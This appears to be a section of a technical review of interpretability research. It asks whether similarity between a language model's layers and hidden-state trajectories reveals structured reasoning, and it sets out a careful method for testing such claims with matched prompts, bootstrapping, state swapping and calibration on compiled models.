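Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, tested whether longer problems take more loops. Their small models received a sequence of operations, such as rearrangements of four objects, and had to give the combined result up to each position, so each result depended on the one before it. For each position, the researchers recorded the loop after which the model's answer stopped changing.

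The models solved the sequence from left to right at a steady rate, so a sequence twice as long took twice as many loops. Models trained with one loop per position solved one position per loop, and those trained with half as many loops solved two. When the researchers replaced the state at one position partway through, the damage spread only to later positions, and positions already solved were mostly unaffected. Later loops used the results of earlier ones, so these models do structured processing in the full sense.

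In an initial set of 64 models on simpler tasks, all were perfect on problems of the trained length, but their accuracy on longer problems ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Neither the cosine similarity between loops nor the effect of skipping a loop distinguished the models that did well on longer problems from those that did poorly. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model that finishes early stays near a fixed point for its remaining loops, where similarity is high and skipping a loop does no harm, regardless of what the model did before.

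They then compared measures in three groups of 16 models, using only problems of the trained length to predict accuracy on longer ones:

| Measure | Rearranging four objects | A harder set of 60 operations | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sequence solved within the allotted loops | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Cosine between successive loops | −0.02 | −0.77 | 0.01 |

The numbers are rank correlations, and parity means tracking whether a count is odd or even. In the one group where cosine similarity was informative, models with higher similarity generalized worse, because the representations in models that had failed to learn the task stopped changing early. The models had at most 25 million parameters, so the result may not apply to large language models.

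Looped models can also follow chains of facts. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) trains a model on questions that chain many facts and scores only the final answer, yet finds that the intermediate entities become readable. In one set of chains, the fourth entity became readable partway through the second loop, while the representation of the previous entity was still present. Here the model adds a new result without erasing the old one, which fits the process reading, although the paper cautions that this doesn't show the old result produced the new one.

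Subramani describes GPT-6 Astra as a looped model and suggests that it can chain facts because looping gives it several chances to retrieve what its early layers store. He says OpenAI attributes this ability to greater general intelligence, not recurrence. Running the same model with fewer loops on two-hop and five-hop questions would help decide between these explanations. If chaining depends on the loops, accuracy should fall first on the five-hop questions.

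## Checking whether the trajectory predicts correct answers

If smooth change across layers is a sign of sound reasoning, it should correlate with correct answers. Some researchers test this by comparing different models, and others by comparing one model's right answers with its wrong ones.

### Better models have more closely coordinated layers

The best case for regularity as a good sign comes from Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*. They ask whether different layers respond to their input in the same way. A layer's Jacobian, $J_l$, is a matrix that gives the change in the layer's update for any small change in its input. It excludes the copy of the input that the residual connection carries forward.

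A singular value decomposition splits the Jacobian into $J_l = U_l S_l V_l^\top$. The columns of $V_l$ are the input directions to which the layer responds, the columns of $U_l$ are the directions in which it writes each response, and $S_l$ holds the strengths $s_{l,i}$ of the responses, largest first. To compare layer $l$ with layer $l'$, Aubry and colleagues take the top $K$ directions of layer $l'$ and check whether they reproduce the strengths of layer $l$:

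$$A = U_{l',K}^\top\, J_l\, V_{l',K} \qquad c_K = 1 - \frac{\lVert A - S_{l,K}\rVert_F}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_{l,i}}$$

If both layers use the same directions in the same order, $A$ equals $S_{l,K}$ and the coupling $c_K$ is 1. Copying can't explain this alignment, because it was absent between different layers of untrained models and grew throughout training in Pythia 6.9B and 12B.

Models with higher coupling, averaged over pairs of layers, tend to score higher on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six tests, including GSM8K and MMLU. A linear fit on coupling accounts for 80 percent of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.8$). The number of parameters, the number of layers and the width of the hidden state predicted the scores less well. Aubry and colleagues studied more than 30 models, but the $R^2$ and p-value they report imply that this comparison used about 25.

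The amount of training may explain much of the correlation. Four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters, all trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, score between 34.8 and 39.3. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, scores 61.3. Coupling grows during training, so it could be a marker of how thoroughly a model has been trained. The researchers compared coupling with the models' size and shape but not with their training data. Many of the models are also closely related, such as the different sizes of Llama 2 and CodeLlama, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

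The formula may also give wider models higher coupling. When two layers share no directions, $A$ is close to zero, but the coupling isn't. If the top $K$ strengths are equal, it is $1 - 1/\sqrt{K}$. For the leaderboard comparison, Aubry and colleagues set $K$ to a tenth of the width, so layers with no shared directions would have a coupling of 0.89 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama 2 70B. Width can't fully explain why coupling predicts the leaderboard scores, because width alone predicts them less well.

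The relationship between coupling and accuracy was even closer in three small image Transformers, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. But the data points are successive checkpoints from three training runs, so anything that rises steadily during training would correlate with accuracy there.

Training also straightened the depth trajectories. With every update scaled to the same length, the ratio of a trajectory's length to the straight-line distance between its ends averaged 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones. For 32 unrelated updates, it would be about 5.7.

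Even if good models have coupled layers, the coupling isn't necessarily a sign of multi-step reasoning. Aubry and colleagues use coupling to explain why engineers can remove or merge layers with little damage, since layers that act along the same directions are partly redundant. Such layers might be repeating a useful operation or making the finer and finer adjustments that Csordás and colleagues describe.

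### Stable layers predict right answers in some models and wrong answers in others

Furuya and Tanimura test layer-to-layer stability most directly. In an appendix, they use the cosine similarity between adjacent layers, averaged over a generated answer, to predict whether the answer is correct. They score each predictor by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A predictor no better than chance gets 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means correct answers tend to score lower.

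| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The first five are reasoning models, and the last two are not. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. With two further sets of exam questions included, the AUROC was below 0.5 in 21 of 25 cases for the reasoning models and above 0.5 in nine of ten cases for the other two. High similarity between layers therefore predicted correct answers fairly well in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but in gpt-oss-20b it predicted wrong ones. A rule learned on one of these models would do worse than chance on the other.

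Measures of detours disagree as well. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averages the states of all the answer's tokens at each layer. It divides the typical distance between the averaged states of successive layers by the straight-line distance between the first and last, and the typical angle between successive layers by the angle between the first and last. Relative to these overall changes, correct answers in Qwen2-7B-Instruct had longer updates but smaller turns in mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension.

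The two results are compatible because an update of the same size changes the direction of a long state less than that of a short one. In a two-dimensional projection, Wang and colleagues found that wrong answers had middle-layer states closer to the origin. They interpret the longer path as more deliberate thinking and the larger turns of wrong answers as instability, so their results partly support both the change reading and the process reading. Zhao and colleagues also divided the change at each layer by the net change, but they reported the opposite result for path length in medical reasoning, where wrong steps took larger detours.

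Wang and colleagues combine their two measures into a score that increases as updates get longer and turns get smaller. When Furuya and Tanimura tested it on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 0.29 for Qwen3-8B.

### Movement from word to word

The results are more consistent along the generation trajectory. Furuya and Tanimura's main score, StALT, measures how far the state at each layer moves from one token to the next, and weights the layers by how large their updates are:

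$$\text{StALT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{l} w_t^l\,\lVert h_t^l - h_{t-1}^l\rVert \qquad w_t^l \propto \exp\big(\lVert h_t^l - h_t^{l-1}\rVert\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of generated tokens, and the weights for each token add up to 1. The exponential gives nearly all the weight to the layer with the largest update. Using only that layer left the results for the Qwen3 models unchanged to four decimal places. Updates tend to be largest near the end of the network, so StALT may largely measure how much the late states change between tokens. That change also depends on what the tokens are.

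In the three Qwen3 models, the internal representations moved more when the answer was correct, with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.84 on GSM8K and MATH-500. In the two models without reasoning training, the AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.59.

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, also follow the generation trajectory, but from one written step to the next. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct label the steps of its GSM8K solutions, then recorded the last layer's state just before each label and just before the final answer. Between the first two steps, the state moved almost equally far in correct and incorrect solutions (170.1 and 169.8 on average). Between the last step and the answer, it moved 115.0 in correct solutions and 101.6 in incorrect ones.

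A classifier that used the late states and changes predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.87, compared with an average of 0.63 for changes between the first two steps. But most of this signal comes from the state's position. The state just before the answer gave an average AUROC of 0.81 across layers on its own, and adding the change since the last step raised it only to 0.83.

| Measure | Trajectory | Tested on | Correct answers, compared with wrong ones |
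|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent-layer cosine (Furuya and Tanimura) | Depth | Five reasoning models | Mostly less similar |
| Adjacent-layer cosine (Furuya and Tanimura) | Depth | Two other models | Mostly more similar |
| Update length over net distance (Wang and colleagues) | Depth | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Longer |
| Turn per layer over total turn (Wang and colleagues) | Depth | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Smaller |
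| Change per layer over net change (Zhao and colleagues) | Depth | Medical reasoning | Smaller |
| StALT (Furuya and Tanimura) | Generation, weighted by change across depth | Three Qwen3 models | More movement |
| Distance between written steps (Sun and colleagues) | Generation | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Same early, more movement late |
| Learned from updates (Damirchi and colleagues) | Both | Supplied answers | No single direction |
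| Learned from updates and states (*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*) | Both | Supplied answers | No single direction |

The generation results agree with each other, but the question of stability concerns changes across layers, and there the direction of the relationship with correct answers depends on the model and the measure.

### What else could produce the signal

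Problem difficulty can make a measure look predictive even if the measure is unrelated to how the model solves the problem. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones. Suppose the states always move more on easy problems, but among problems of the same difficulty they move equally far whether the answer is right or wrong. Three quarters of the correct answers then come from easy problems, but only an eighth of the wrong ones do. Movement therefore predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.81, about what StALT achieves on GSM8K.

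Some evidence suggests that problem difficulty contributes to StALT's predictive power. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, StALT had an AUROC of 0.77 using only the first quarter of each answer and 0.84 using the whole answer, so much of the signal is present early. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would remove the effect of difficulty.

Answer length is another possible explanation, since these models tend to write less when they are right. Token count alone gave an AUROC of 0.83 for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and 0.77 for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA-Diamond, where StALT reached only 0.60. But length isn't the whole explanation. StALT still predicted correctness among Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 answers of similar length, and Sun and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.85 after balancing the lengths of right and wrong solutions, compared with 0.65 for the number of steps alone.

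The trajectory may also reflect the model's confidence. The average probability of the most likely token had an AUROC of 0.77 for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. On exam questions outside science and engineering, it scored 0.72 and StALT scored 0.68. Sun and colleagues found that logit-lens measures of confidence reached 0.77 on their problems, while their trajectory classifier averaged 0.85 over three runs. This comparison doesn't show how much the classifier would add to confidence and length together.

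Wording and topic affect how much the states change. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures effort by the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in deep layers, which it calls the deep-thinking ratio. Function words such as "and" often settle early, while the tokens after a plus or equals sign settle late. An answer with more equations would therefore tend to have a higher ratio, whether or not it needed more effort. Topic could have a similar effect in a test that mixes subjects, if the model is better at some than others.

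Changing the format weakened Sun and colleagues' classifier considerably. They trained it on GSM8K solutions with labeled steps. Its AUROC was 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU, but only 0.60 on GSM8K solutions without the required format. The last result is the most damaging because the subject and kind of problem were the same as in training.

Furuya and Tanimura tried to establish the connection to reasoning by varying how much Qwen3-4B had to reason. On competition-style mathematics problems, both StALT and accuracy rose when they turned on thinking mode. When they put worked solutions in the prompt, accuracy rose but StALT fell for both correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the solutions also raised accuracy slightly and lowered StALT. They conclude that the model reasoned less in the last two cases because it could rely on the solutions.

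On GPQA-Diamond, turning on thinking mode raised accuracy substantially but lowered StALT. The researchers attribute the drop in StALT to time spent recalling facts. That is plausible, but it lets StALT count as a sign of reasoning whether it rises or falls as accuracy improves. An independent measure of how much the model reasoned would make the test much stronger.

Sun and colleagues also pushed the model's state back toward the average path of correct solutions whenever a solution strayed too far from it. Accuracy rose from 75.4 to 83.0 percent on six-step problems and from 67.7 to 75.4 percent on seven-step problems, but hardly changed on shorter ones. This suggests that the state's position matters for long solutions. The percentages are consistent with gains of 13 problems out of 171 and 5 out of 65, so the effect needs to be tested on more problems.

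### The dispute over subtracting neighboring states

Damirchi and colleagues avoid differences in difficulty and topic by having their classifier choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The classifier could still use the wording to identify the correct answer. To reduce the effect of wording, they subtract each layer's state from the next layer's and train a small recurrent network on the resulting updates, in order. They reason that information about the words changes little from layer to layer, so subtraction removes most of it.

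The network was trained on Llama-3.1-8B's internal states for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Across eight other benchmarks, it chose correctly 79.3 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.5 percent for a probe on one middle layer. A version that ignored the order of the updates reached 73.2 percent, so the order seems to carry information too.

One of these results looks suspicious. The network trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9 percent on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no reading questions, while the network trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1 percent. A difference in format or scoring may have made the correct answers easy to identify.

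*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* objects that information about reasoning can also stay constant across layers. If a model has computed that a passage contradicts a claim, that result may stay unchanged through many layers, and subtraction would cancel it along with information about the wording. Using the same model as Damirchi and colleagues, the paper found that a probe on a single state chose the correct ARC-Challenge answer 68.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.2 percent for the network that reads only updates. But the state also revealed more of the answer's wording.

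Subtracting each layer's representation from the next discards very little information, because the updates together lack only the initial embedding. A result that stays constant from layer 12 onward still appears in the update that added it. The dispute is therefore mostly about which information a small classifier can easily find.

The paper's detector combines the updates with two partial descriptions of the state. One replaces the state with the nearest of 128 learned reference points, and the other keeps the state's direction, but not its length, at six middle layers. On benchmarks left out of its training, the detector was 7 to 12 percentage points more accurate than one using the updates alone and 10 to 21 points more accurate than a probe. Adding either description of the state helped on nearly every benchmark.

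Damirchi and colleagues' own comparison of states and updates gave mixed results. The same recurrent network transferred better with full states than with updates when they trained it on ARC-Challenge (83.6 against 79.3 percent), about equally well when they trained it on an easier set of science questions, and worse when they trained it on OpenBookQA (69.9 against 76.8 percent). It is also unclear how well the update method works, because they reported 82.2 percent on ARC-Challenge after training on the same benchmark, 20 points more than the later paper measured. The two papers may have used different data splits or scoring.

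Neither approach shows that the model reasoned well, because in both the model reads a finished answer instead of working one out, and most of the questions require choosing a plausible answer rather than a long derivation. The combined detector also recognized factual errors after training only on reasoning benchmarks, which the paper takes as a sign that it detects correctness in general. For completions with a single altered fact, the model's own probability for each option worked better than the detector (72.3 versus 58.2 percent on news articles).

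### Models agree more on the problems they fail

Similarity can even be higher on problems that most models get wrong. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) used CKA to compare different models instead of different layers. They recorded the state at the last prompt token in 14 models on 800 problems from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Overlap between nearest neighbors was also higher on the harder problems.

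The direction also depends on the task here. On GSM8K, CKA was 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they acknowledge proposing this after seeing the result. The gap between hard and easy problems averages 0.02 across the four benchmarks, compared with 0.067 when all the problems are combined. Part of the combined gap may therefore arise because the hard and easy problems come from the benchmarks in different proportions.

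They attribute the higher agreement on hard problems to attention, which was spread over more tokens when fewer models solved the problem. Longer prompts could also spread attention more widely, so prompt length needs a separate check.

Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between models comes from their shared architecture. But the high score may instead come from a bias in standard CKA, which is inflated when there are few inputs relative to the number of dimensions. Two unrelated sets of 800 states, each spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, would score about 0.84. The same bias probably explains why CKA reached 0.912 on the five problems that every model solved.

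The paper also reports that similarity is 0.875 before the first layer where a probe can predict correctness and 0.274 after it. This would mean that models process questions similarly but produce answers differently. However, the paper elsewhere gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

Finally, Usama and Chang tested whether models use the information that predicts correctness. A probe trained on one model was right 66 percent of the time about whether another model would answer correctly, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions these probes rely on, only 1.5 percent of predictions changed on the five problems that all the models had solved, and 5.5 percent changed on the 224 that at least ten had solved. The models may store the same information in other directions. But a state can also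 indicate that a question is easy, and so that the answer will probably be right, without containing any of the steps that lead to the answer.

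## Designing a test that can tell reasoning from residual similarity

Suppose someone claims that model A reasons more consistently than model B because A's mean adjacent-layer cosine is 0.97 and B's is 0.93. (All numbers for A and B are invented.) If each update is at right angles to the state, these cosines correspond to updates about 0.25 and 0.40 times as long as the state. So far, the evidence shows only that A makes smaller updates relative to its state.

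The number of layers alone could explain the gap. If every layer added an unrelated update of equal length, the average cosine would be 0.97 in a 64-layer model and 0.93 in a 20-layer model, which would account for the whole gap if A and B had those depths. But if both have 32 layers and an untrained copy of each averages 0.95, then training made A's updates smaller relative to its states and B's larger. Depth can't explain this difference, but reasoning is only one of its possible causes.

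A difference between models can come entirely from an unmatched baseline, as Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) found in *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models*. They trained small models that apply 24 layers per token, as four loops of six layers, two loops of twelve, or a single pass through 24. Models trained with more loops scored higher when every model ran 32 loops (accuracy was 0.91, 0.84 and 0.49), but that was eight times as many loops as the first model was trained with and 32 times as many as the last. When each model ran eight times its trained number, accuracy was 0.91, 0.92 and 0.83, with no detectable difference.

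We also need to make the claim about A and B measurable, so we define "reasons more consistently" to mean that A's later layers use intermediate results from earlier layers on a larger share of problems than B's do.

### Changing only the number of steps

The next check compares each model with itself. A prompt might begin, "Start at Ana and follow the list two times," and continue with a shuffled list of sentences such as "Ana points to Ben" and "Ben points to Cal." The model has to answer with a single name, without writing out any steps. A second prompt changes only "two" to "four", so the pair matches in length, topic, and all other vocabulary. The instruction comes first because a token's state can't reflect later words.

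Under the copying reading, similarity should be the same for both prompts. Under the change reading, it should be lower for the four-step prompt, and under the process reading, the stable stretch should be longer for that prompt. Suppose model A's average cosine similarity is the same for both prompts, while model B's is 0.008 lower for the four-step prompt. This would weaken the claim that stability is a sign of structured reasoning, because only the less stable model's similarity changes with the number of steps. The claim would be stronger if A's stable stretch instead grew from 14 layers to 18 and B's didn't grow.

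The number word could cause a difference by itself, so a control pair can include the same two words but ask the model to ignore the number and repeat Ana's name. A researcher can also shuffle each list into ten orders and compare the versions of a problem that the model got right with those it got wrong.

Published comparisons are rarely this well matched. Pandey and colleagues report that the difference in turning angle between multi-step prompts and rewordings nearly disappeared in untrained models. Even if that result holds up, trained models also respond to length, vocabulary and topic, so comparing them with untrained models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

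*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* comes closer, using family stories that require composing 2 to 10 relationships (hops) and contain no distracting facts. In pretrained models, the size and direction of updates did not vary consistently with the number of hops. In GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on the task, the cosine between update and state was markedly lower for stories with more hops at almost every model size. But each hop adds a sentence, so story length could explain part of this difference. The hop count also overstates the number of reasoning steps, because adding a brother or sister usually leaves the answer unchanged.

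### Choosing the layers and the measure in advance

A researcher who tries four measures, three ways of choosing tokens and four ranges of layers has 48 chances to find a difference. If the tests were independent and no real difference existed, there would be a 91 percent chance that at least one was significant at the 5 percent level. For A and B, the plan might specify the centered cosine at layers 9 to 24, averaged over all tokens after the number word, excluding those with massive activations. The researcher can choose these settings on one set of problems and test them on new ones.

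*Towards Computational Provenance* (2026) illustrates this with three small Transformers trained only to give correct answers. The plan was to test probes for an intermediate result on one model, at 20 preselected combinations of layer and token position. The other two models were reserved for replication, which would go ahead only if the first met criteria set beforehand.

The plan should also require that the models can do the task. Viakhirev and colleagues analyzed a model on a task only if its peak accuracy was at least 0.30 and more than 0.05 above what guessing or a constant answer would achieve. Huginn, one of their three released models, failed this requirement on every task, so they drew no conclusion from it.

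When each layer is tested separately, a chance difference can look like a meaningful stage. Neighboring layers share most of their state, so a chance difference at layer 12 will probably appear at layers 11 and 13 too. One remedy is to swap the "two" and "four" labels at random within pairs, many times, and record the largest difference at any layer each time. The difference under the original labels should exceed nearly all of these recorded values.

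### Resampling whole prompts

A test with 200 matched pairs, 60 tokens per prompt and 16 layers would give 192,000 differences in cosine. These are not independent observations, because tokens in one prompt share a context and each layer's input is the previous layer's output.

If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.0001 for their average. The correct calculation first averages within each pair. If the 200 pair averages have a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error is 0.0014, about twelve times larger. B's drop of 0.008 would still be distinguishable from zero, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.011 to −0.005. A drop of 0.0005 would not be, although it would look highly significant under the wrong calculation.

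A bootstrap gives such an interval without assuming a particular distribution:

1. Draw 200 pairs at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keep all the tokens and layers of each pair together.
2. Compute the average difference for A and for B on the same drawn pairs, then subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

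If several pairs come from the same list of names, the researcher should draw whole lists instead.

The same issue affects correlations across layers. For example, *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* reports a correlation of −0.15 for layer removal in OLMo. A correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time with 280 independent points (28 layers on ten datasets), but about 45 percent of the time with 28. The effective number of independent points is closer to 28 because the cosine scores hardly vary between datasets.

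Resampling prompts supports conclusions about these two models only. To claim that A's training method produces more consistent reasoning, a researcher needs several models trained by each method. Viakhirev and colleagues therefore treated each training run as one observation and trained 16 models for each version in their main comparison. With six models per version, their test could detect a difference only if models of one version beat models of the other in at least 86 percent of pairings.

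### Swapping an intermediate result

None of these checks shows that later layers use an intermediate result. To test that, a researcher can insert a hidden state from one problem into another. Suppose the original four-step problem leads from Ana through Ben, Cal and Dov to Eve, so the halfway result is Cal. In the second problem, the halfway result is Gus. Two further steps from Gus lead to Ida in the original problem's list but to Kit in the second problem's list.

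The researcher uses a probe on separate problems to find where the halfway result is readable, then inserts the second problem's state there. If the model answers Ida, it has combined the inserted result with the original list, which is direct evidence of structured processing. If it answers Kit, the inserted state probably already contained the second problem's answer. If it still answers Eve, the inserted result had no effect. As a control, the researcher inserts a state from a third problem whose halfway result is also Cal, which should leave the answer at Eve.

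If A answered Ida in 70 percent of trials and B in 30 percent, A would use intermediate results more often on this task. But that wouldn't justify the "because" in the original claim, since the two models differ in many ways and their difference in cosine may be unrelated to the result.

### Calibration on models with known steps

To show that representations stay similar between layers because a model is reasoning, researchers would have to measure similarity in models whose reasoning steps they already know. A useful measure should recover those steps and no longer find them after the researchers destroy them. No published study appears to have tested adjacent-layer similarity this way.

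The nearest work, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), compares whole models instead of neighboring layers. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and built 100 Transformers to run each one. Their score is high when representation similarity can't distinguish two models from variants of each other. It was high for models running the same program, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Representation similarity can therefore contain information about an algorithm, at least when researchers compare many versions of it.

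Sun and Toneva wrote their programs in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond roughly to attention and MLP sublayers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into Transformer weights. Each variable gets its own coordinates in the residual stream, so the update that writes a new variable is at right angles to the state.

One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The first MLP marks each "x" with a 1, and the second attention sublayer averages the marks. The other two sublayers do nothing, so the cosine there is 1, as it should be. In the two active sublayers, the cosine depends on the size of the number written, not on its role in the program. Suppose the starting state contains three 1s, for the token, its position and a constant. At an "x", the first MLP lowers the cosine to 0.87. At any other token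 it writes 0 and the cosine stays at 1, although the MLP has classified that token too. When attention then writes its result at an "x", the cosine is 0.97 if the fraction is one half and 0.99 if it is one quarter.

No measure computed from hidden states alone can show whether this model uses its intermediate result. The original token's coordinate for "x" contains the same 1 or 0 as the mark, so someone could rewire the attention sublayer to read that coordinate instead. Every hidden state would stay the same, but the model would no longer use the intermediate result. Changing the mark and checking whether the output changes would distinguish the two versions.

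Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a minimum bar because these models are unrealistic, with mostly zero weights and no normalization. *TracrBench* (2024) provides 121 RASP programs with compiled models. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 models that are more realistic. They are trained so that swapping an internal value that belongs to the known algorithm changes the output as it would in the algorithm itself, while swapping any other value has no effect.

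Small models trained to follow pointers are another option. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, trained GPT-2-style models with two to six layers to follow up to 16 hops through a sequence of letters. The first token gives the number of hops, so changing it produces a matched pair. Each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could handle, from four with four layers to 16 with six. Their construction needs $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ layers for $k$ hops because it combines two jumps into one twice as long. Going from two steps to four may take only one more layer, so a test designed to find one layer per step would miss the extra steps.

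On four-hop problems, the four-layer model's attention patterns matched jumps of one, two and then four hops. On 16-hop problems, it got 61 percent of tokens wrong and showed no clear pattern after the second layer. A useful similarity measure should distinguish these cases. The six-layer model solves both kinds of problem, so testing it can show whether the number of hops alone changes the score.

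One such test already counts against using the length of a model's state as a measure. When Viakhirev and colleagues removed the normalization between loops from the released model Ouro-2.6B, its accuracy on logic circuits fell from 0.64 to zero at the number of loops used in training. The length of its state stayed below about twice its value after one loop, so it was a poor indicator of the failure. A probe for the answer was a better indicator, because its accuracy on the altered states fell to about chance.

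A calibration also has to confirm that each model learned its task. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) found that small Transformers failed to learn whether one point in a graph can reach another, even with only eight points. The calibration should also cover many models. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* ranked pairs of networks by similarity and by differences in behavior, and on one difficult set no similarity measure predicted the behavioral differences better than chance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that similarity between networks depends on how difficult their features are as well as on which features they share, which is one reason for such failures.

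### The strongest claim each outcome permits

| Outcome for A and B | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| The gap disappears when the recordings exclude massive activations and the final normalization | The original gap came from how the researcher recorded the states |
| Untrained copies show the same gap | A's design or initialization gives it smaller relative updates |
| Only the trained models show the gap, and A's similarity doesn't change with the number of steps | Training gave A smaller relative updates |
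| A's similarity changes with the number of steps in matched pairs, but not in the control pairs | A's similarity reflects something about how it handles longer problems |
| Swapping a halfway result changes A's answer as predicted more often than B's | A uses intermediate results more often on this task, whatever its cosine |
| The measure also recovers known steps across many calibration models and fails when the steps are destroyed | On similar tasks and models, A's similarity is evidence that it uses intermediate results more consistently |
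| All of this holds across several independently trained models of each type | The conclusion extends from A and B to their types of model |
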